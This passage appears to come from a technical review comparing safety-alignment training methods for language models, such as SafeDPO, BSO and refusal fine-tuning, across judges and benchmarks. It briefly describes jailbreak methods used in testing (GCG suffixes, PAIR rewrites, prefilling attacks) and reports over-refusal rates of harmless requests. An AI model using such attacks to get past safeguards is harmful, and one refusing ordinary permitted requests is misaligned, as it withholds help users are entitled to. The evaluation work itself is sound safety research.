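The judge then makes the gap look smaller but leaves the ranking unchanged. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, human annotators marked 186 of 500 answers unsafe, while a language-model judge marked 226. The judge flagged 14 per cent of the answers that people considered safe ($f$) and missed 2 per cent of the unsafe ones ($m$). With these rates, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 8.5.

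A judge can rank models wrongly when its error rate differs between them. The judge in that study tended to flag safe answers because they contained alarming words. Suppose it wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the answers from a model that discusses the topic safely, but none from a model that refuses. The two models would then appear 14 points apart, even though all their answers were safe.

Agreement between judges also depends on the type of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models rate the same answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows more than two judges and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For English questions about violence, crime and similar harms, alpha for the safety ratings was 0.60. For questions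 such as those seeking financial advice, it was −0.04. Most of the PKU-SafeRLHF categories resemble the first group, so judges are probably more reliable on that dataset, but they may not be as reliable on other kinds of risk.

When models' scores are far enough apart, the choice of judge may hardly affect their order. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to score 15,822 answers to Bengali prompts. The overall attack success rate differed by 3.6 points between the judges, but their rankings of the models had a rank correlation of 0.98.

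For the methods compared here, the best guide to the judge's effect is how much the gaps between Kim and colleagues' own models change with the judge. The table shows how many percentage points SafeDPO leads by in harmless ratio.

| SafeDPO's lead over | Version 1.0 | Unified | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 4.8 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 23.0 | 21.2 | 16.2 | – |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 47.1 | 47.1 | 41.4 | – |
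| Starting model | 50.8 | 51.4 | 47.0 | 51.3 |
| DPO-HELPFUL | 60.0 | 59.3 | 56.6 | – |

The same lead varies by 3 to 7 points depending on the judge. As a rule of thumb, a lead of less than about 7 points under one judge is weak evidence, even with many prompts. A lead of more than 10 points is much more convincing if a judge from another source confirms it. This rule accounts only for variation between judges, and differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

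Even with a large number of prompts, the size of SafeDPO's safety lead over Safe RLHF depends on the judge. Under the unified judge, only SafeDPO's answer was safe on 72 prompts, and only Safe RLHF's was safe on nine, a lead of 63 prompts. Under GPT-4, the counts were 27 and zero, so the lead was less than half as large. Chance in the choice of prompts cannot easily explain either lead.

### Claims that hold under every judge

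The next table combines GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 because they come from the same company and both tend to rate unsafe answers as unhelpful. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

| Claim | Version 1.0 | Unified | GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO is safer than all three versions of plain DPO | yes | yes | yes | not tested |
| SafeDPO is more helpful than DPO-HARMLESS | yes | yes | yes | not tested |
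| SafeDPO gives fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF | yes | yes | yes | too close to tell |
| SafeDPO is more helpful than Safe RLHF | no | too close to tell | yes | too close to tell |
| DPO-HELPFUL is more helpful than SafeDPO | yes | yes | no | not tested |
| Safe RLHF is the most helpful model | yes | no | no | no |

SafeDPO's advantage over DPO-HARMLESS without a safety margin is the most important of these results, because it holds for both safety and helpfulness under every automatic judge. Kim and colleagues report only unified-judge scores for the version with a margin, which was 3 points less safe than SafeDPO. With another judge, a difference that small could disappear or reverse.

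The claim that SafeDPO is more helpful than Safe RLHF depends on GPT judges. Safe RLHF ranks as the most helpful model only under a judge that closely resembles its own reward model. SafeDPO is less helpful than DPO-HELPFUL if a helpful answer is one that gives users what they asked for, but not if a good refusal also counts as help.

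## Retests on newer base models

The SafeDPO scores reported so far come from Kim and colleagues, who designed the method. In 2026, three other groups used it to train different models. Two of these groups compared it with plain DPO trained to prefer the safe answer in every safe-unsafe pair.

### Eight base models

Cherednichenko and Klypa ran the largest of these tests in September 2026. They used pretraining-only models of 7 to 12 billion parameters from eight families, so that developers' safety training would not affect the comparison. They fine-tuned each model to follow instructions on the Alpaca dataset of about 52,000 examples, then trained it with four preference methods on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

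Plain DPO saw only safe-unsafe pairs, with the safe answer always preferred. SafeDPO followed its own rules for swapping and dropping pairs, and so also learned from pairs of two safe answers. The third method was IPO, with its squared loss. The fourth method, Suan, is their own. Its loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\Big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\Big(\tfrac12\,g_\theta(x,y)\Big).$$

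The constant τ weakens the gradient, whereas SafeDPO's margin strengthens it. With τ = 1, the gradient weight is 0.27 when the two answers are equally likely and falls to 0.002 once the safe answer leads by 5 nats. SafeDPO with Δ = 10 and β = 0.1 keeps widening the gap until it reaches around 100 nats. Suan's second term pulls the probability of each answer back towards its value in the reference model.

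The table gives averages over the eight models, calculated from the paper's per-model results. Quality is a language-model judge's score, from 1 to 5, for responses to ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Measure | Fine-tuned only | Plain DPO | SafeDPO | IPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 39.6% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 26.3% | 11.6% |
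| AdvBench, attack success | 42.6% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| OR-Bench, over-refusal | 1.9% | 31.7% | 20.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| XSTest, over-refusal | 4.2% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| ArenaHard, quality | 3.72 | 3.36 | 2.01 | 3.55 | 3.88 |
| MMLU, correct answers | 59.0% | 54.6% | 49.9% | 58.3% | 57.7% |

Plain DPO matched SafeDPO on HarmBench and trailed it by four points on AdvBench. It refused more harmless requests than SafeDPO but wrote much better answers to difficult requests. SafeDPO's quality score was slightly below the 2.07 that the same models averaged before instruction tuning, so something evidently went wrong in training.

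Kim and colleagues suggested reducing over-refusal by replacing the DPO loss with one like IPO's. As the IPO column shows, IPO avoided most of the over-refusal here, but about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Suan had as little over-refusal as IPO on OR-Bench and less than half its attack success rate. It still let through at least twice as many attacks as plain DPO, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "superior safety alignment" unless over-refusal counts as part of safety.

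#### The spread between models

Each cell below shows the plain DPO figure, then the SafeDPO figure. AlpacaEval measures quality on 129 ordinary requests, using the same scale as ArenaHard.

| Base model | HarmBench, attack success | OR-Bench, over-refusal | AlpacaEval, quality | ArenaHard, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 6.3%, 3.4% | 45.4%, 26.7% | 3.79, 2.80 | 2.99, 1.84 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 3.7%, 6.4% | 29.1%, 10.9% | 4.16, 4.01 | 3.89, 2.45 |
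| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2%, 4.3% | 29.9%, 21.9% | 4.05, 3.13 | 3.77, 2.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7%, 3.3% | 11.1%, 18.9% | 3.58, 2.13 | 2.89, 1.55 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.3%, 7.6% | 34.6%, 19.4% | 4.28, 4.03 | 3.82, 1.67 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.1%, 4.1% | 33.8%, 22.3% | 4.01, 3.45 | 3.65, 2.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.3%, 5.0% | 38.2%, 24.1% | 3.65, 2.56 | 2.78, 1.92 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7.0%, 6.6% | 31.5%, 20.8% | 3.88, 3.12 | 3.12, 2.01 |

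On HarmBench, SafeDPO was safer than plain DPO on four models and less safe on the other four. With 450 prompts, chance could explain most of these gaps. The two clearest exceptions are Gemma-2 and Qwen-3, and SafeDPO was safer on one and less safe on the other. It over-refused less than plain DPO on every model except Gemma-2, but its ArenaHard answers were worse on all eight.

A low attack success rate can result from damage to the model, since a model that writes nonsense can't give usable instructions for a crime. This seems to have happened to Gemma-2. After SafeDPO training, its MMLU score fell from 64 to 33 per cent, not far above guessing, and its score on ARC, a test of school science, fell from 75 to 38 per cent. Cherednichenko and Klypa therefore grey out safety figures from badly degraded models, but the averages above include them.

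Falcon-3 and Qwen-3 are more informative because their AlpacaEval scores after SafeDPO were within a quarter of a point of their scores after plain DPO. On both models, HarmBench attacks succeeded more often against SafeDPO than against plain DPO, and SafeDPO refused far fewer harmless requests. SafeDPO also scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, another test of answer quality. On these two models, then, SafeDPO looks less cautious than plain DPO trained on safe-unsafe pairs alone.

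The training pairs may explain the difference. Plain DPO was trained only on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, and for risky questions the safe answer is often a refusal. SafeDPO was also trained on pairs of two safe answers with the more helpful one preferred, which may have taught the model to answer when it safely could. If so, those pairs help limit over-refusal, though the two methods also used different margins.

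Even these two models did badly on ArenaHard. For that test, the researchers allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens and always chose the likeliest next token. On the other quality tests, they limited answers to 512 tokens and chose tokens with some randomness. A slightly damaged model has more room to go wrong in a long answer, and always choosing the likeliest token encourages repetition. The Mistral model trained with plain DPO also repeated itself. When asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, it refused and then printed the same refusal again.

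#### Why this is not a clean replication

Cherednichenko and Klypa had limited computing power, so they compressed the models to 4 bits per weight and trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the frozen model. They made one pass over the data at a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, whereas Kim and colleagues made three passes at $10^{-6}$.

Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than whole models, so the 200-fold difference overstates how much more aggressive the new training was, but that training was probably still too aggressive. *HARC* (2026), a study of another safety method, trained a plain-DPO baseline with adapters of the same rank, also on safe-unsafe pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. It used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, a quarter of the rate in the new training, for only about 188 steps.

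A high learning rate is likely to hurt SafeDPO more than plain DPO, because SafeDPO's margin keeps the gradient near full strength for much longer. A margin of 10, which was harmless at the original learning rate, could therefore reduce helpfulness here, as a margin of 50 did in the original experiments.

Tuning also favoured Suan. The baselines kept the default settings from their own papers, while the researchers chose Suan's τ from five values and then varied its β. They chose τ using AlpacaEval, XSTest and a set of malicious prompts, all of which they also used in the final comparison. On Llama-3.1, they tried several values of β for DPO and SafeDPO, and Suan stayed ahead on helpfulness and over-refusal at every value. But they don't report trying different learning rates, and the learning rate is the setting most likely to have damaged SafeDPO.

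Small differences in these tables mean little. The paper reports results for Suan on Llama-3.1 with τ = 1 and β = 0.1 twice, first in the tuning experiment and then in the main results. The AlpacaEval score changes from 4.60 to 4.46, and the XSTest over-refusal rate from 7.0 to 6.2 per cent. The researchers name the judge that scored quality, a small open model called Flow-Judge, but not the one that decided which answers were unsafe or counted as refusals.

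A supplementary table raises a more serious doubt. It gives AlpacaEval scores for models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, instead of PKU-SafeRLHF. All 32 scores for preference-trained models equal the corresponding PKU-SafeRLHF score multiplied by a constant for each method and rounded: 0.84 for SafeDPO, 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.90 for IPO and 0.92 for Suan. Separate training runs on eight different models would not produce such uniform ratios. Cherednichenko and Klypa describe the lower scores only as a slight degradation. Whatever the cause, the table cannot count as evidence about a second dataset, and it is a reason to rerun the main results from the public code before relying on them.

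### Likelihood displacement

The same study measured likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely during training. For example, if SafeDPO training lowers the log-probability of the unsafe answer A by 120 nats and that of the safe answer B by 20, the gap grows by 100 nats, as the margin requires, but B becomes about 485 million times less likely than at the start.

Cherednichenko and Klypa found that on Gemma-2, Suan, whose second term directly penalises such a fall, avoided the marked fall that occurred under DPO and SafeDPO. The parameter β is supposed to control how close the model stays to the reference model. They found that raising it kept the model closer consistently in Suan, but not reliably in DPO or SafeDPO.

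Displacement has been linked to both over-refusal and poor quality. The link with quality is plausible, since SafeDPO damaged Gemma-2 more than any other model, but the link with over-refusal is weaker. Gemma-2 trained with plain DPO showed clear displacement, yet it refused fewer harmless requests than any of the other seven plain-DPO models. Measuring displacement on all eight would show whether the models with the most displacement are the ones that over-refuse.

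### SafeDPO as one member of a family

In *BSO* (Bregman Safety Optimization), published in May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues stayed closer to the original experiment. They used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and judged the results with the same unified reward and cost models. They trained two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, with BSO for three epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

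#### The derivation

The derivation begins with a penalty $C$ on every unsafe answer, so the score to maximise is $r(x,y) - C\,h$, where $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. For any pair, the best model's odds are a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\cdot\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}\cdot e^{-C(h_w-h_l)/\beta}.$$

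Here $p$ is the probability that annotators find $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$. The factors are the odds in the reference model, the odds on helpfulness and a correction for safety. For the running pair with β = 0.1 and $C$ = 10, the helpfulness factor favours A by 15 nats and the safety factor favours B by 100 nats. The difference accounts for B's 85-nat lead under a margin of 10.

If $G$ is the gap between the trained model's two log-ratios, the equation above holds when

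$$R_\theta = e^{-\beta G - C(h_w-h_l)} \quad\text{equals}\quad \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Training then tries to bring $R_\theta$ as close as possible to these odds against the preferred answer, as measured by a Bregman divergence. Such a divergence can be built from any strictly convex function. Different functions give different losses, but with unlimited capacity and data they all have the same best model. One choice of function gives the loss $\log(1+R_\theta)$, which is SafeDPO's loss with Δ = $C$.

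The margin is therefore the size of the penalty on an unsafe answer. But the argument assumes that the labels reflect helpfulness, and SafeDPO's swapped labels do not. Nguyen and colleagues justify swapping and dropping with a separate argument, that a very large $C$ on the original labels makes some gradients vanish and others explode. They therefore derive only SafeDPO's loss as a special case, and its relabelling remains a practical approximation.

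#### A much stronger push

In SafeDPO, a pair's gradient weight is $R_\theta/(1+R_\theta)$, which never exceeds one. Nguyen and colleagues wanted safe-unsafe pairs to count for more, so their preferred loss has the weight

$$\frac{R_\theta^{\,1+a}+R_\theta^{-a}}{4},$$

where $a$ sets how strongly the loss amplifies those pairs. For two safe answers, the initial weight is one half, as in plain DPO.

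The paper's best setting was $C$ = 30 and $a$ = 0.2. At the start of training, a safe-unsafe pair with the safe answer preferred has $R_\theta = e^{30}$, so by this formula its weight is about $10^{15}$. Gradient clipping limits the size of each step but doesn't change the proportions within a batch. A single such pair would therefore far outweigh the pairs of safe answers in its batch until the gap had grown much larger. Unless the code bounds $R_\theta$, it is hard to see how the method preserves the safe pairs' influence, as the paper argues it does.

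#### The sweep and the ranking

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values of $C$ from 5 to 50 on the 0.5B model. Small values kept the model helpful but made it only marginally safer. At $C$ = 30, the model was slightly safer than SafeDPO and still helpful. At 40 and above, both helpfulness and safety fell. Raising $a$ to 0.6 or 1.0 made both collapse.

The weak effect of a small $C$ is one of the few results that count against the view that relabelling accounts for most of the safety gain. Kim and colleagues found that relabelling alone, with no margin, made a model about as safe as Safe RLHF. On this much smaller model, relabelling plus a small penalty seems to have improved safety little. However, the two experiments also used different losses and starting models, and the sweep has no run at $C$ = 0, which would have removed the safety term.

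In the main comparison, the supervised fine-tuned models gave helpful but often unsafe answers. Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO were all safer but less helpful. BSO had the best combination of safety and helpfulness on both models, though its lead was smaller on the 3B model. DeepSeek-V4, a judge unconnected to the Safe RLHF project, also ranked BSO first on the 3B model for both safety and helpfulness. It rated SafeDPO relatively high on safety, and Safe RLHF and SACPO fell between SafeDPO and the fine-tuned model. This agrees with the original finding that SafeDPO gives fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF.

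The paper plots these results without giving exact figures and reports no repeated runs. It also doesn't describe separate data for choosing $C$ and $a$, so BSO's lead may partly come from picking the best of many settings on the test prompts. SafeDPO had no comparable search over its margin.

The comparison does not include plain DPO. A training run on the 0.5B model took about 20 minutes on one GPU, so running the original DPO loss on SafeDPO's swapped pairs would have taken very little compute. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell from BSO's lead whether any of these safety terms improves on good labels alone.

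### Plain DPO and SafeDPO on the same pairs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, ran nearly that comparison while testing a new method. They trained three 7-billion-parameter chat models on 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. They kept the original preferences for the 10,000 harmless prompts. For the 10,000 risky prompts, they used only safe-unsafe pairs and always preferred the safe answer. SafeDPO therefore had no pairs to swap on the risky prompts, so the main difference from plain DPO was the margin.

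The table gives the percentage of safe answers, first for plain DPO and then for SafeDPO. StrongReject contains plainly worded harmful requests, and the XSTest column covers only that benchmark's unsafe prompts. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request up to 20 times.

| Starting model | StrongReject | XSTest, unsafe | GCG | PAIR | Mean of the four |
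|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 84.0, 86.5 | 81.5, 80.5 | 93.5, 90.9 | 76.0, 68.0 | 83.8, 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.3, 72.2 | 79.0, 81.5 | 65.3, 46.7 | 72.0, 78.0 | 71.6, 69.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 78.9, 80.5 | 82.0, 85.5 | 90.5, 79.2 | 56.0, 52.0 | 76.8, 74.3 |

With all three models, SafeDPO beat plain DPO on StrongReject by about two points, but plain DPO had the better mean, mainly because it resisted GCG better. Both leads are uncertain, because the GCG attacks came from only 25 prompts and the PAIR attacks from 50, and a single model, Qwen3-14B, judged the answers. The gaps on PAIR amount to two to four prompts.

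The two methods also kept the models' general abilities about equally well. Their scores on tests of arithmetic, factual knowledge, robustness to altered wording and general alignment never differed by more than 1.4 points. Plain DPO's average over these four tests and the four safety tests was 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than SafeDPO's on every model. Zhao and colleagues did not test over-refusal.

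The margin may have had little effect because it matters mainly when the gap between two answers is wide. Zhao and colleagues made one pass over the data at learning rates between $3\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$, so many gaps may never have grown wide enough. Cherednichenko and Klypa used a far higher rate, and SafeDPO's text often broke down. The margin's effect seems to depend heavily on the length of training and the learning rate. Neither paper reports testing several margins at its own learning rate, which a developer would need to do.

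Another experiment in the same paper suggests that widening the gap in implicit reward between two answers does not always make a model safer. Zhao and colleagues used an information-theoretic measure of how closely each answer relates to its prompt, and split the data by how much the two answers in a pair differed on it. Plain DPO opened a wider reward gap on the half with larger differences, but the resulting Mistral model was slightly less safe, by 1.3 points on StrongReject and 4 on XSTest.

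A single margin may also suit some kinds of harm better than others. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each harm category its own margin, which rises while the model gives unsafe answers in that category and falls once the model improves. The paper argues that a model trained with one uniform safety signal can look safe on average but remain unsafe in a minority of categories. In tests on two base models against six baselines, it reports better overall safety and helpfulness and a smaller gap between the best and worst categories. The other retests give no results by harm category, so plain DPO and SafeDPO could both have the same weakness without it showing in the averages.

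### Which rankings held

The table lists the reruns of all the methods, including those on the original models. In the two retests of SafeDPO against plain DPO, plain DPO was trained on a different selection of preference pairs than in the original comparison, so a different ranking does not mean that the original measurements were wrong.

| Original ranking | Rerun by | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
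| C-DPO above plain DPO on helpfulness labels | nobody | unknown |
| MoCAN above PeCAN | Kim and colleagues, same starting model | no, PeCAN was much safer but less helpful |
| MODPO above DPO soups | Li and colleagues, Llama 2; Huang, Lin and colleagues, Llama 3 | yes |
| SACPO above Safe RLHF on safety and helpfulness | Kim and colleagues, released SACPO models | no, about equally safe and no more helpful |
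| SafeDPO safer than Safe RLHF and SACPO | Nguyen and colleagues, 3B model | apparently yes, with DeepSeek-V4 as judge |
| SafeDPO safer than plain DPO | Cherednichenko and Klypa, eight models | on AdvBench but not on HarmBench |
| SafeDPO safer than plain DPO | Zhao and colleagues, three models | on StrongReject but not on the mean of four tests |
| SafeDPO more helpful than plain DPO on harmlessness labels | Cherednichenko and Klypa, with safe-unsafe pairs | no, lower ArenaHard quality on all eight models |

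## Plain DPO with a tuned data mix, and models trained to refuse

In the eight-model retest, plain DPO refused nearly a third of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. A developer who saw that result would probably change the training data before changing the loss. Papers that propose a constrained variant rarely test plain DPO with adjusted data, and usually report a single training run on a fixed set of pairs. They also tend to omit an older, simpler approach, fine-tuning the model on written refusals, which needs no preference pairs.

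### What goes into a mix

Tuned mixing keeps the original DPO loss and searches for the best training set and settings. If a share $s$ of the pairs concerns safety and the rest concern general quality, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mix}} = s\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{safety}} + (1-s)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{general}}.$$

This is the same loss weighting as in the MODPO experiments, except that the data mix sets the weight. The developer trains models at several values of $s$ and compares them on validation prompts that appear in neither the training set nor the final test. The developer compares learning rates and values of β in the same way.

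The developer also decides who writes the safe and unsafe answers, and whether to include borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. For example, if a prompt asks how to kill a Python process, the developer would label the working command as preferred and a refusal as rejected.

DPO on general preference pairs, without any safety pairs, can undo earlier safety training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that had learned to refuse then went through DPO on Chatbot Arena data, in which users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Their refusal rate fell by 9.1 percentage points overall, averaged over three seeds. The drop was 1.6 points on AdvBench, 10.2 on BeaverTails and 15.5 on XSTest's unsafe prompts, so testing on AdvBench alone would have missed most of it.

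### Safety pairs alone

An early test of plain DPO for safety used no general pairs. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained an instruction-tuned Falcon 11B on 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safe answer preferred to a less safe one. They tried 11 preference losses, all without safety constraints. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge answers to about 14,000 plainly worded risky prompts and 31,000 adversarial ones. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions.

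| Training | Safe answers, plain prompts | Attack success, adversarial prompts | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.4% | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Plain DPO | 99.3% | 1.0% | 37.3% |
| Robust DPO, which allows for wrong labels | 99.9% | 0.1% | 38.7% |
| IPO | 99.9% | 0.1% | 27.4% |
| Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) | 98.0% | 3.5% | 37.1% |
| ORPO, which has no reference model | 66.4% | 33.1% | – |

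Ten of the 11 losses, all but ORPO, made at least 95 per cent of answers to the plain prompts safe. The choice among those ten therefore mattered little on these pairs, and a constraint had almost no room to improve on plain DPO. The ranking of losses doesn't seem to carry over to other set-ups. IPO was among the safest here, but it let about a quarter of attacks through in the eight-model retest.

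Alami and colleagues did not test over-refusal, so it is unclear how much usefulness was lost for this safety. They conclude that general ability fell, especially in mathematics, but the starting model solved only 1.2 per cent of the mathematics problems, so its fall to 0.4 per cent under DPO is weak evidence of a loss. Plain DPO's scores on the other five general tests changed by less than three points. Alami and colleagues recommend NCA as the best balance of safety and ability, although plain DPO was safer and about as good on most of the general tests.

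### Safety data in open training recipes

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's recipe for turning Llama 3.1 into a chat model, includes a test that isolates the effect of safety data, though in supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. Removing the safety datasets lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7. Most other scores barely changed. The knowledge score on MMLU went from 62.1 to 62.0, and the score on AlpacaEval's everyday requests stayed at 12.4.

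The developers also found that contrastive prompts helped prevent over-refusal. These came from sources such as CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. This supports including borderline prompts in a data mix, although the paper gives no separate figure for their effect.

There is less evidence on DPO. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers by rating helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, so harm was not among the criteria. The final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs and no separate safety dataset, though it reused prompts from the fine-tuning stage. One trial mix included CoCoNot. The model trained on it averaged 61.2 over all tests, against 62.3 for the best mix, but no trial used the same mix without CoCoNot, and the comparison doesn't include safety scores.

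*Olmo 3* (2025), a later recipe, does include safety prompts in the preference data for its reasoning model. It takes 927 of them from CoCoNot, compared with 40,701 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Its developers also paired good answers with much worse ones, on the theory that the difference within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer.

### Who writes the answers

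In safety training, a large difference between the two answers in a pair may teach the model the wrong thing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More is Less* by changing the source of the answers while keeping plain DPO and the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. They used six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each already fine-tuned on an equal mix of general and safety data. GPT-4o then scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to 100 AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's per-model results. The last column instead counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack.

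| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's preferred answer | the model's own | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's | the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model's | the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Best from six small models | worst from the same six | 28% | 63% |
| Best from 11 models of all sizes | worst from the same 11 | 22% | 36% |
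| The dataset's original pairs | the dataset's original pairs | 26% | 74% |
| The model's own best | the model's own worst | 14% | 54% |

A reward model chose the best and worst answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, training on the model's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate on all six base models. By the keyword measure, training on answers from the pool of 11 models did at least as well on all six. The models trained on their own answers may give more safe answers that aren't outright refusals, which the keyword measure would count as failures.

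Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results in the first three rows to how easily those pairs can be told apart. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The model may have learned GPT-4o's style instead of its caution. Obvious surface differences don't seem to explain the poor results, since matching the answers' length and relevance and cleaning up their formatting changed attack success by no more than 9 points, and not always for the better.

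The labelling rule may matter as much as the source of the answers. In the first three rows, the model's own answer was always labelled as rejected, even if it was a good refusal. After safety fine-tuning, many of those answers were probably safe, so training would have pushed the model away from safe behaviour. In the rows with a reward model, an answer was labelled as rejected only if it scored badly. Among the three sets chosen that way, attack success ranged only from 14 to 28 per cent, so the source explains much less than the full table suggests.

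The study that found an advantage for self-generated data also did not test for over-refusal or measure the general ability of its safety-trained models. Its finding that general scores hardly changed comes from separate models trained on UltraFeedback prompts.

Filtering can also reduce the amount of data needed. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), plain DPO on 1,000 high-quality pairs gave Qwen2.5-1.5B an attack success rate of 24 per cent, against 25 per cent with 5,000 unfiltered pairs. A fifth of the data gave a similar result, but the one-point difference is not evidence of an improvement because each figure comes from a single run. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs did better than DPO on the larger original set.

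The most basic choice in a DPO data mix is the share of safety pairs, but none of these experiments varies that share while keeping everything else fixed.

### How refusal training differs

Refusal training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful prompts with safe answers, usually refusals. For a prompt $x$ and safe answer $y_s$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_s\mid x).$$

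The unsafe answer doesn't appear in the loss, so the loss falls only if the safe answer becomes more likely, whereas the DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the two answers widens.

Suppose the reference model gives the unsafe answer A 49 per cent of the time, the safe answer B 1 per cent of the time, and a third answer 50 per cent of the time. DPO could raise B's log-probability relative to A's by 10 nats by making A 22,000 times less likely and leaving B where it is. With β = 0.1, its loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.31, yet the model would now give the third answer 99 per cent of the time. If that answer is also harmful, the model would be no safer. The SFT loss on B would stay at 4.6, because B's probability has not changed.

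Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse this weakness in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, and also how DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows. In SFT, the weight on the safe answer's log-probability stays at one, and the gradient shrinks only as the answer becomes nearly certain.

A lower β or SafeDPO's margin would slow the fading, but neither would guarantee that the safe answer itself becomes more likely.

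### The dual-objective comparison

The dual-objective loss, DOOR, combines refusal training with a separate term that pushes down the harmful answer $y_h$:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x, y_h^{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,g_\theta(x,y_h)\big).$$

Here $y_h^{<k}$ is a short opening from the harmful answer, so the model is trained to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing the reference model with a safer model, such as one trained with DPO.

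Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B for 10 passes over the data with each method. They also fine-tuned the models on harmless Alpaca requests to protect general ability. Each table cell gives the Llama result, then the Gemma result. The first three columns are attack success rates. Prefilling means starting the model's answer with harmful text, and HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning.

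| Method | Prefilling | GCG | Multi-turn | HellaSwag | XSTest, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7%, 34.6% | 30.7%, 19.0% | 52.1%, 55.4% | 57.7%, 53.6% | 40.9%, 42.2% |
| Refusal SFT | 7.1%, 1.0% | 14.3%, 15.6% | 51.1%, 50.5% | 56.4%, 51.3% | 39.6%, 40.0% |
| Plain DPO | 21.0%, 6.0% | 13.3%, 14.8% | 52.1%, 44.6% | 56.4%, 47.8% | 45.6%, 43.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5%, 0.9% | 9.3%, 10.6% | 48.9%, 52.5% | 56.5%, 50.4% | 40.7%, 40.7% |
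| W-DOOR | 3.4%, 0.5% | 9.3%, 10.3% | 44.7%, 34.7% | 57.3%, 50.7% | 44.0%, 44.0% |

Refusal SFT was much better than DPO at resisting prefilling attacks, in which the answer begins harmfully, but the two were within a point of each other on GCG. Part of the prefilling gap may come from the data, because the SFT model was trained on examples with harmful openings and the results table doesn't show whether the DPO model was. In a separate test, adding such examples made DPO more resistant to prefilling too.

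DOOR resisted GCG better than either of the simpler methods on both models. This is reasonable evidence that a better loss can help, but DOOR's extra term is not a safety constraint like those in C-DPO or SafeDPO, and the paper includes no such variant. DPO also used only one value of β, 0.5, which is fairly high, so its gradient faded early. Tuning β might have closed part of the gap.

The XSTest column may not measure over-refusal, although the paper describes it that way. Even the original models refuse about 40 per cent of prompts, and unsafe prompts make up 44 per cent of the full XSTest set. If the test used the full set, most of these refusals were correct.

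### When refusal training works and DPO does not

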